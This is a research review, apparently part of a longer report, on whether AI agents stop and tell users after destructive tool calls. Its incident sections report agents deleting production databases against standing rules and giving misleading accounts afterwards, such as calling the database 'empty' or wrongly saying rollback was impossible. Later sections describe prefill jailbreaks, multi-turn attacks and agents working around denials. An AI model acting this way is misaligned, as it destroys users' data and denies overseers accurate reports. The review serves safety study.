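Like an agent at step 7, an agent whose call has just been blocked has tried something it should not have and must now decide what to do. GAP included blocked calls, but it did not separately score what the agent did next. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) recorded that decision directly.

He gave five small open-weight models ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file, and planted an instruction in what they read, for example to delete the file. An access control blocked any call outside the task, and the model then made one more decision. "Safe continuation" in the table means that the model then either made a permitted call that worked or made no tool call.

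| Model | Chose a forbidden call | Safe continuation after the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B | 9% | 100% |

Together, the models continued safely after 86% of denials. No harmful call ran at this stage, but the same access control was still in force and would have blocked any repeated attempt. The remaining 14% may include repeated attempts as well as malformed replies. The measure is generous because it counts an agent as continuing safely even if it gives up or writes a wrong summary.

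Mistral rarely chose a forbidden call but was the worst at recovering after it did, while Gemma chose one half the time and nearly always continued safely. In these tests, avoiding a mistake and recovering from one were different abilities, though five models are too few to establish a general rule. A model that rarely makes destructive calls may therefore still do badly at step 7.

The wording of the denial matters somewhat. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents formally verified guardrails for tool calls, compares a bare denial with one that explains which requirement the call failed to meet. After bare denials, the small model Qwen3.5-2B often retried the same action, making 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. With explanations, blocked calls across all the models fell from 983 to 719. Agents also met the missing requirement and then successfully repeated the call for 9.1% of denied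 actions, up from 5.5%. The paper calls these cases recoveries, but the agent still completes the original action, and an agent that sensibly abandoned it would not count.

Stronger agents also tend to keep going. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict security controls. The agents weren't told about the controls and saw only ordinary error messages. Some retried, some looked for another way to do the task and some gave up. Under the strictest controls, every agent's solve rate fell, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions rather than early stops.

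Persistence was often reasonable, because the tasks were legitimate and the researchers found a permitted solution for most of them. But an agent that treats a setback as an obstacle to its goal has little reason to check whether it should have made the call.

All of these results probably make agents look better than they would at step 7. A denial comes before any damage and signals that something was wrong with the model's call. The output "Table dropped" gives no such signal, and the agent would have a loss to report.

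### How benchmarks score a late stop

Many safety benchmarks must already contain runs in which an agent makes a harmful call and then stops, but their scoring does not count them separately. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, instructs its judge model to mark a run as harmful once a dangerous call has completed, even if the agent reports an error at the end. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly notes that one practical step towards a harmful goal can count as a failure even if the model later refuses. AgentHarm instead counts a run with a late refusal as a refusal.

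Counting the run as harmful makes sense for measuring prevention, because the later refusal doesn't undo the call. But it gives an agent that stops after one deletion the same score as one that also deletes the backups. Researchers could learn more from existing runs by separately scoring what each agent did after its first completed harmful call. In Beam's tests, though, the simulated user is malicious, so a late stop might be a delayed refusal. Only runs with a harmless request, like the one in the disk-space example, can show an agent recognising its own mistake.

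## Do agents tell the user about damage they have done?

Most of the tests in the previous section recorded what the agent did next, but few recorded what it told the user. If an agent stops without reporting the damage, the user has no reason to look for a backup and may learn of the loss only after newer backups have replaced the one they needed.

It is hard to tell from news reports whether an agent disclosed damage without being asked, because the reports usually quote the agent's apology and leave out what the user typed just before it. Three sets of incidents are documented well enough to compare the task, the call that did the damage, what the agent did next, and what prompted its account.

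### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent builds and hosts apps from instructions in ordinary language. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze and a file of standing instructions barred it from making changes without explicit permission. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

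The agent later said that the damaging call was `npm run db:push`, a script that usually changes a database's structure to match an app's code. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin's screenshots show the agent first writing that "the database appears empty". It then admitted to breaking the standing instructions and, when asked further, confirmed that it had deleted the whole database. Fortune also reports that the admission came after questioning. The first message alerted Lemkin to a problem, but it presented the empty database as something the agent had found. This falls short of flagging because the user still doesn't know that the agent caused the problem.

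The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was therefore impossible. The rollback worked when he tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

The two companies explain this differently. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. An agent without the documentation could easily make the false claim about the rollback, but the lack of documentation does not explain the message about an empty database.

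The agent wrote that it ran the command because it "panicked" on seeing that the database appeared empty, so by its own account the database appeared empty before the command ran. If that order is right, either a query had misled the agent or something else had already removed the data. In the second case, the agent confessed to a command that had not deleted the data. The public accounts do not settle the point.

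### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. Cursor, an AI code editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as 24 April 2026.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account of the founder, Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

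Crane then describes asking the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken a rule against running destructive commands without being asked. Neither Crane nor Railway reports whether the agent had mentioned the deletion before he asked, so the best-known confession in this literature is not evidence for or against agents flagging damage unprompted.

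Crane and Railway disagreed about the damage. Crane wrote that the backups were deleted along with the volume, leaving a copy that was three months old. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

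An agent in this position cannot know what backups its hosting provider keeps off-site. A useful report would have named the deleted volume and the token used, and told Crane to ask Railway immediately whether a copy existed. Replit's agent made the mistake of announcing that recovery was impossible, which could have stopped Lemkin from trying.

Abdelwahab also asserts that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person would stop and ask for help. The post contains no data to support this, and Railway had an interest in shifting attention from its own interface, which until that week deleted volumes immediately when called this way.

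### GPT-5.6, July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had already described a destructive mistake that Sol, the largest of them, made inside the company with virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Users began complaining within days of the release. A Chinese news article by 鹭羽 (2026), *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, includes a complaint from the investor and founder Matt Shumer. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Reportedly Deleted Software Engineer's Production Database During Local Testing* covers another, from the software engineer Bruno Lemos. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot of what his agent said.

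| User | Task | What the agent did | The agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee | Delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 | Could not find them in one place, so it killed processes and removed working copies of code on machines 5, 6 and 7 | Unsaved work on machine 6 may be lost |
| Shumer | A coding task | Deleted almost all the files on his Mac | It had caused a serious data loss, noticed, and ended the process, but many files were gone |
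| Lemos | Create sample data for local testing | Ran the tests, then emptied the users table of the live database | It "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" |

According to a summary that OpenAI published from its monitoring model, Sol "later acknowledged" the possible loss in the virtual machine case and stopped after the user objected. 鹭羽 assumes the objection came before the acknowledgement, which would mean that Sol neither reported the damage nor stopped until the user objected. But the summary is also consistent with Sol acknowledging the loss first, which would mean that it reported some of the damage unprompted but kept going.

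Shumer's case offers the best evidence of an agent stopping its own destructive action. The agent said it noticed the deletion while it was still running and ended it without prompting from him. But it said this in answer to his question about what had happened, and no published source independently confirms it. The agent may have been about to tell him anyway.

Lemos's agent may have had no indication that it was acting on live data. The setting for the test database's address pointed to the production database, so the command would have looked like routine cleanup after a test. The published accounts do not establish whether the agent reported the damage unprompted or only after Lemos asked. He had made a manual backup an hour earlier.

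Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gave the company's public explanation in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). He said the deletions mostly happened when Codex had full access to the computer, with neither a sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) nor automatic review. The model would try to redefine `HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It would then delete the user's real folder, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

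This is a plausible explanation for the lost home folders, but it doesn't cover the other two cases in the table. Lemos's loss came from a wrong database address, and the agent that chose machines 5, 6 and 7 had read the right numbers. The explanation also doesn't address whether the agents noticed the damage. A successful `rm -rf` prints nothing, so the agent would not see even a line like "Table dropped". Some agents that stay silent may have failed to detect the damage, and better honesty training would not fix that.

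The companies' repairs mostly aimed to prevent data loss or make it reversible. Replit began separating development databases from production ones, and Railway now waits 48 hours before a deletion becomes final. Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a brief second-hand report. Only one of the repairs, Replit's decision to give its agent the company's documentation, relates to what an agent tells a user after a loss.

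### What a confession shows

None of these accounts clearly shows an agent raising its own deletion before anyone asked. Several show an agent describing the fault well afterwards, which is a different ability. With T for the transcript up to the destructive call's result, and q for a question such as "Why did you delete that?", the two probabilities are

P(describes the fault | T, q) and P(raises the fault | T)

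When an agent confesses after the user asks what happened, the confession is evidence about how likely it is to admit damage when asked. The question helps the model a lot, since the model can infer from it that something is missing, that the user is unhappy and roughly where to look. The probability that an agent admits damage when asked could be close to 1 while the probability that it reports damage unprompted is close to 0.

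A confession is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model answering q reads the transcript and writes a plausible explanation, which another model could also do. Willison (2025) quotes an example in which Claude Code wiped most of a user's Mac and Claude then found the cause using only the log. It identified the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where the final `~/` stands for the entire home folder. Claude's explanation was as clear as any of the confessions, although it referred to the agent in the third person, as "the Claude Code instance".

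The word "panicked" in the Replit case may likewise correspond to something in the model's processing, or it may just be how people explain rash acts in the text that models learn from. We can't tell which from the confession alone. Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, though still imperfect. OpenAI reads such reasoning to judge misalignment in agents, and its monitor's summaries describe a case where Sol recorded an equation in a research draft as computed and verified although it "knew it had not" done the work. Here too, the admission came only after Sol was challenged and found that its script had been given the known answer.

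A model might also confess to things it did not do. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that agents run on the same flattering models as consumer chatbots, so no one should rely on them to decide who is to blame. The article treats such a forceful confession as a hint that the user was at fault. That is speculation in the PocketOS case, but the general worry is reasonable because a model trained to please may agree with an angry user.

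A tester could separate these possibilities by cutting off a transcript just after a destructive call and letting the agent finish from there without interruption. The flagging rate is the share of final reports that mention the damage. In runs where the report doesn't mention it, the tester would then ask "Did anything go wrong?" to find out how many agents could describe the damage when prompted. The tester would also ask this of agents that had deleted only disposable files, to measure how often agents report damage that didn't happen.

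Confessions are still useful. Lemkin's agent named a command that an engineer could look up in the logs. But its claim about recovery was wrong, and a user who believed it would have lost the data permanently.

### Recognising harm in another agent's work and in one's own

An agent has to recognise damage before it can report it. R-Judge, a 2024 benchmark, tests this by having a model read 569 records of other agents at work and judge whether each agent behaved unsafely. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 74.42%, and no other model did significantly better than guessing.

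Those models are old, and the monitoring model in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tests, described earlier, caught nearly all the known serious cases. Models can now often recognise harm when they are given a transcript and asked to look for it. An agent at step 7 has a harder task, because it must notice the harm in its own transcript without being asked to look.

Self-Correction Bench (2025), by Ken Tsui, tests whether models are less likely to correct an ordinary error when it is their own. It puts an identical mistake either in the user's message or in the model's earlier output. Fourteen open-weight models without reasoning training often corrected the mistake when it was the user's but continued from it when it was their own. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and puts it at 64.5% on average. Adding only "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct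 their own mistakes but mostly did not.

Tsui suggests that the cause is training data that rarely shows someone making an error and then fixing it. Qi and colleagues gave a similar diagnosis for harmful text, so there is reason to hope that recovery examples could teach models a more general habit of checking what they have done. But the mistakes in this benchmark are errors in calculation and reasoning, which the model can fix by writing the right answer. The result may also not hold for current agents, most of which have had reasoning training.

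*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested models as monitors on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the action appeared in their own previous turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the action was not enough to produce the effect, so the action's position in the conversation seems to matter more than the model's belief about who wrote it.

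An agent at step 7 is in the worse of those two positions, because it wrote `DROP TABLE orders_2025` in its own turn. A developer could get around this by having a second copy of the model review the transcript. The copy would be more likely to flag the lost table, and the harness could pass its warning to the owner. Because that safeguard is built around the model, it would not count as transfer from text training.

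### How often do agents report damage?

Incident reports cannot show how often agents tell users about damage, because people write these reports when something has gone wrong. In the public reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, among cases where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% lied, for instance by inventing test results or recovery steps. Some of the apologies may have followed a complaint from the user, so the 21% does not measure how often agents reported damage unprompted.

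Even a perfect count of flagging in such reports could mislead, because users who are told about damage at once can often repair it and may be less likely to post about it. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents make 100,000 destructive calls and flag 80% of them. If one in 1,000 users posts about flagged damage and one in 100 posts about unflagged damage, there would be 80 posts about flagged calls and 200 about unflagged ones. The reports would then suggest that agents flag about 29% of their destructive calls.

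| | Destructive calls | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80,000 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20,000 | 200 |

In this example, agents flag four out of five mistakes, yet the agent did not tell the user in 200 of the 280 public reports (71%). The bias can also go the other way, because people don't report damage they haven't noticed. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Security researchers supplied the cases in the last group, most of which were silent leaks of passwords or keys. If an agent corrupted an ordinary user's file and the user never noticed, the case would not appear in these figures.

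OpenAI's investigation has the same limitation. Sottiaux referred to "a handful of reports", and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI considers such deletions extremely rare. Neither gives the number of sessions or the number of deletions that users never reported.

Among published studies, Wang and colleagues' controlled tests probably come closest to measuring how often agents flag damage, because they gave agents planted histories of harm without asking whether anything was wrong. Even the best model acknowledged the harm only about half the time. However, the tests covered only the next message, and an agent might wait to report the harm in its final report.

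System cards include a related measure, how often a model misreports its work. In a resampling test like the one described earlier, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. Sol misrepresented whether it had completed the work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often.

These results are encouraging but fairly uncertain. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. When it checked the method by comparing simulations of GPT-5.5 with that model's real traffic, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, which is a slightly larger change than a 30% drop. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error. The conversations were also ordinary chats, in which the model had usually not destroyed anything.

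OpenAI's simulations of coding agents, in which Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5, gave less favourable results. The company lists deceptive reports to users among the forms of misalignment in coding, along with careless destructive actions and getting around restrictions. It describes most of this behaviour as mild, such as overstating success. Even a mild case would matter for step 7, because a report that "Disk usage is down and all tables are healthy" would be enough to keep the owner from checking.

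The card also suggests that a model's reasoning may be an unreliable measure of whether it flags problems to the user. In tests with unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks, OpenAI examined cases that a monitor had missed when it could read only the reasoning. In that reasoning, Sol often recognised that its tools were unavailable and sometimes planned to disclose this, but its final answer could still present unverified work as finished.

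## Why might many tool steps weaken recovery?

A model can detect a problem and still continue. Researchers have looked inside models to see how this happens within a single answer, which is short enough to study token by token. An agent's transcript is longer and contains tool results, earlier mistakes and sometimes summaries, any of which could make recovery harder.

### Inside a single answer

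Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined small open-weight models that stop refusing when their answer is made to begin with "Sure, here is". This prefill cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. To test whether the model's internal state still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, on that state. On a scale where 1 means harmful, harmful requests scored an average of 0.975 when the model complied after the prefill and 0.966 when it refused without it. Harmless requests scored 0.055.

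Part of this result follows from how the probe works. It reads the model's state at the end of the request, which a later prefill can't change. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) instead took readings at every token of the prefill. Signals linked to harmfulness and to refusal both weakened as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level of harmless conversations, while the harmfulness signal was still detectable. The models' tendency to refuse seems to fade faster than their representation of harm.

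Kwon also tested how the prefill keeps the answer going. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, so Kwon blocked roughly the first nine new tokens from attending to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%. They were 1% when Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the input, and 4% when Kwon blocked attention to the prefill only for later tokens.

Removing the same attention also reduced harmful content in a base model, which has no safety training. It fell from 64% of answers to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon removed attention elsewhere. Because the base model has no trained refusal for a prefill to suppress, Kwon concludes that the prefill works mainly through ordinary continuation. Safety training mostly affects what happens once the prefill's influence weakens, when the trained model tends to default to refusing.

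The model also keeps the ability to refuse. Kwon measured how the model's internal state differs between refusing and complying, then added that difference to the internal state during the early part of prefilled answers. The model refused 74% of the time, compared with 0% after a random change of the same size.

These results are relevant to agents because ordinary continuation doesn't depend on the text being harmful. A model that has just written `DROP TABLE orders_2025` during a cleanup may write `DROP TABLE payments_2025` for the same reason it would finish any other list. But Kwon's experiments covered only the prefill and about 18 tokens after it, whereas at step 7 a tool result and the start of a new turn come between one deletion and the next.

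### A new turn at every step

The new turn may help recovery. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues restored refusals by inserting the assistant header in the middle of an answer, and used probes to find out why this works. They collected about 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations, cut the answers to 500 tokens and read the models' internal states every 25 tokens. At an inserted header, a probe distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes that read the last token of the answer consistently did worse.

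In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless conversations looked much alike at the end of the prompt. As the answer grew longer, they became easier to tell apart at the header but harder at the answer's last token. The state at the header therefore reflects what the model has written as well as what the user asked for. This matters at step 7, where the request was harmless and all evidence of a mistake came after it.

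An agent gets a new turn after every tool result, so training it to act on this evidence in text might also help it stop after a destructive call. This is an inference, because the experiments used only text and the probes may respond to dangerous topics rather than mistakes.

Recognizing harm is not enough to make an agent stop. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) asked models to assess harmful agent tasks before starting them, and the models put the probability of harm above 99%. The agents in the incidents described earlier also began a new turn after each tool result, and many continued anyway.

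Each new turn is also another chance to stop. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of steps 7 to 12, independently of the others. The chance that it stops by the end is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

If the 20% chance instead halves at every step, the total chance of stopping is about 35%. The agent saves the backups only if it stops at step 7 or 8, which has a probability of 36% if the chance stays at 20% and 28% if it halves. Real chances are not independent, since a model that overlooks the refund description at step 7 will probably overlook it at step 8 too. Still, the example shows that a longer run weakens recovery only if something makes the agent less likely to stop as it goes on, or removes the evidence it needs.

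### Errors already in the transcript

Mistakes may make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. In the simplest version, the model receives a word each turn, looks up the word's number in a list and adds that number to a running total. If the model gets each step right with a constant probability p, the chance of no errors in t steps is pᵗ. With p = 0.99, that chance falls below half at step 69.

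The models did worse than a constant p would predict, because they became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length alone hardly affected them. Adding errors made even these models less accurate, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

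The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to pursue the task rather than continue the pattern. The software also removes old reasoning from the history, which may help by letting the model approach each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

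Most current agents reason before they act, so this form of self-conditioning may matter less than it once did. But reasoning doesn't always protect an agent from what it has read. When Jia and colleagues tested agents on planted instructions, reasoning made Qwen3 less likely to obey them, but Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely.

Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in benchmarks of agents that shop or answer research questions, but they did not test destructive calls. At step 7, only one of the six earlier steps was a mistake, and it appears in the transcript as a success. It is unclear whether one such step would have the same effect as a long run of wrong sums.

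*State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* proposes a related effect, in which an agent's action can put its environment into a risky state that may make the next risky action more likely. In the disk-space example, the table `payments_2025` might look useless once the orders it refers to are gone. An agent could then reason carefully about the current database and still drop the table.

### Inheriting the wrong goal

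An agent may also gradually move away from the user's original goal, which researchers call goal drift. Freeing disk space helps the shop's owner only if the shop keeps working, but over several cleanup steps, an agent might start to treat free space as the whole goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to invest in low-emission companies. Their drift score is roughly the share of the budget invested against the stated goal. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the seven newer agents scored at or near zero.

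The newer agents did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after those 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally increased it. Reasoning models resisted it better, but even with reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

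In a harder test, the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and the next ten steps before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares GPT-4o-mini had bought. In this report's terms, they stopped but did not repair, even though the system prompt told them to manage the whole budget.

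Longer histories seemed to make drift worse. Most models drifted more in the 32-step version than in a 16-step one, and the earlier *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) also found more drift when models had pursued a temporary goal for longer.

The effect depends heavily on the task, though. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to sort a queue of patients by a stated rule. Most models recovered much better there, perhaps because sorting a queue leaves fewer choices than managing investments. Neither simulation included a destructive call, and the agents could reverse a bad investment by selling it.

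### Very long transcripts

The length of a transcript alone could also change a model's behaviour. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful tasks from AgentHarm. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

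It's hard to attribute these changes to safety training because the models also became much worse at harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast completed none of them with 200,000 tokens of filler. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model that can no longer follow its instructions may refuse or do nothing harmful, and neither would count as recovery.

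They also separated immediate refusals from those that came after at least one tool call. Late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with the amount of filler, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers took this to mean that length weakens the first check on a request. It also shows that some agents could still stop after they had started, which is a little encouraging for recovery.

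Two models also did worse when the filler came after the task than when it came before. An agent's transcript likewise grows after the user's instruction, pushing it further back. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserted text disrupted a count the model had to keep over many steps far more than it disrupted the work within each step. An agent with a very long transcript might therefore carry out each command correctly but lose track of what it has already deleted.

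Most of the filler effects appeared in contexts much longer than the disk-space job, which would reach 100,000 tokens only if its tool results included enormous logs. The filler in the main tests was also random or unrelated text, whereas an agent's transcript is mostly about its own work.

### Harm spread over several steps

Some harmful tasks become hard to recognise when a user divides them into ordinary-looking requests. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark built from 365 harmful tasks for agents that use files, databases, browsers and other tools. A model rewrote each task as a series of messages, 3.19 on average. One example replaces a request to delete everything at once, which the agent would refuse, with a request to list the folders and then a request to delete each one.

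Agents completed more of the harmful tasks in this form, by 16 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Completion rose even though a refusal at any point in the series counted as a refusal, which gave agents several chances to stop.

Li and colleagues then lengthened 70 of the series for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dividing the harm among more messages raised the completion rate further, and inserting unrelated tasks between the original messages raised it by less. This is some of the most direct evidence that intervening work weakens an agent's safety, and some of the tasks involve deletion. But each "turn" is a new message from a user who wants the harm, whereas the disk-space agent receives one harmless message and then makes twelve tool calls.

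*Helpful to a Fault* also found that agents completed more of AgentHarm's illicit tasks when an automated attacker led them through the steps. *APort Vault* (2026) is a counterexample. It replayed single-message and multi-message versions of attempts to make a payment agent send unauthorised transfers.

| Type of attempt | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Forged receipts | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
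| False claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| Planted instructions | 1 of 1,358 | 1 of 1,341 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from forged receipts. Most kinds of attempt almost never worked in either version, so an average over all the attempts would wrongly suggest that long conversations are generally dangerous. The paper covers only payments and warns against applying the result to other kinds of attack, but it shows that a single figure for the effect of "more turns" can mislead.

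These studies also differ in how much of the transcript is harmful. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as k/T, the number of segments that advance the attack divided by the total number of segments in a run. Every user message in MT-AgentRisk advances the attack, so k/T is 1. In a second benchmark, which plants instructions in otherwise ordinary runs, the ratio is 0.26. If each tool call counts as a segment, the ratio in the disk-space job is 1/6, or about 0.17, just after step 6. The agent in that job has to notice one bad call among mostly good ones, which MT-AgentRisk doesn't test.

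### Results that report success

At step 7, the agent's most recent information is "Table dropped". *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) offers some evidence that a record of success can outweigh a warning. Agents in its experiment had access to a malicious tool, and what they read about the tool varied by condition, with 60 runs in each.

| What the agent reads | Malicious tool gets through |
|---|---|
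| No warning | 100% |
| A strong warning label on the tool | 0% |
| A memory of earlier success, no warning | 100% |
| The warning label and the memory | 60% |
| The warning label, and a memory marked as less authoritative | 1.7% |

The warning label worked perfectly until the agent also had a memory of the tool succeeding. Step 7 has a similar conflict, because "used by refunds" is a reason to stop, but "Table dropped" looks like a sign that the plan is going well. The description is also much weaker than a warning label because it contains no instruction against deleting anything.

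The result in the last row is more encouraging, since agents nearly always heeded the label again once the memory came with a note that lowered its authority. A harness could try adding a similar note to each tool result, explaining that success means only that the command ran. However, the experiment tested whether agents use a dangerous tool, and none of them had to recover from a deletion. The size of the effect also varied with the underlying model.

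In the same setting, repeated pressure from the user raised the rate at which the malicious tool got through only from 0% to at most 8.3%. The agent's beliefs about earlier events mattered more than how many times the user asked.

### Summaries that leave out the mistake

Compaction replaces older messages with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods on four advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in long research and programming tasks. The summaries kept information that the agent could reread from disk but dropped some rules that it could not reread.

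This pattern is particularly bad for the disk-space agent. In most databases, dropping a table also deletes its description. After step 6, the words "used by refunds" exist only in the transcript. If a summary leaves them out, the agent can inspect the whole database without finding any sign that it made a mistake.

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that an agent cannot detect errors in a summary by reading only the summary. The summary can also add misleading material. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that most call for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent cannot distinguish the summariser's plan from a fact that a tool established. A line such as "Next: drop `payments_2025`" could then look like a settled instruction.

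Researchers have proposed several remedies, each of which leaves a gap in this example:

- *Prune the Summary, Not the History* checks each entry against the original transcript and removes those without support. This could remove an invented plan, but it would not restore a missing description.
- *Governance Decay* (2026) found that compaction can delete safety rules, and it preserves them by pinning them in place. The owner could pin a rule against deleting business records, but nobody would have known to pin the description of one table.
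- *CompactionRL* (2026) trains a model to write better summaries by rewarding it when the whole task succeeds. Its summaries are meant to include completed actions and unresolved errors. But a deletion that returned "Table dropped" is not an error in the log, and a reward for freeing disk space gives the model no reason to record it as one.

Saving the full transcript to a file would preserve the evidence. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* included a method that did this, but the method did not consistently beat ordinary summaries. An agent that has forgotten its mistake would also have no reason to search the file.

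### Which causes act when?

The causes would affect the disk-space agent at different times. The table covers the case where the agent carries out its planned deletions at steps 7 and 8.

| Possible cause | At step 7 | At step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continuation | Another deletion follows naturally from the last one | A cheerful report follows naturally from a list of finished jobs |
| Earlier errors | One destructive call in six steps | Three destructive calls in eleven steps |
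| Goal drift | Free space may already have replaced the owner's real goal | The agent may judge its work only by the space it freed |
| Separated evidence | The description is three steps before the result it explains | The description is nine steps back |
| Success messages | "Table dropped" looks like progress | Several more success messages have followed |
| Transcript length | Probably no effect | Possible, if the logs are very large |
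| Summaries | No effect unless compaction has just happened | May have removed the description, the deletion or both |

Length and summaries therefore matter mainly at step 12, while the other causes can already weaken recovery at step 7. The models' leniency towards their own actions, described in the previous section, could add to any of these effects.

At step 7, the evidence is still in the model's context, so training a stronger habit of checking its own work might be enough. By step 12, that habit would fail if compaction had removed the evidence. An agent that reports each deletion as soon as it happens avoids this problem, because the owner then has a record that compaction can't remove.

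### Are newer models better over long runs?

Many of these experiments used models that are now at least a year old. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to bypass its safety training much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, "including across longer trajectories". In one OpenAI test, automated attackers adapted over several messages. Astra did better than earlier models, even though it had not been trained against those attackers.

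Two other tests in OpenAI's system card are closer to step 7 because they begin mid-task, just after the agent has met an obstacle. In the first, a reviewing model has rejected the agent's proposed action and told it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. In the second, the environment returns a warning, such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI created both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

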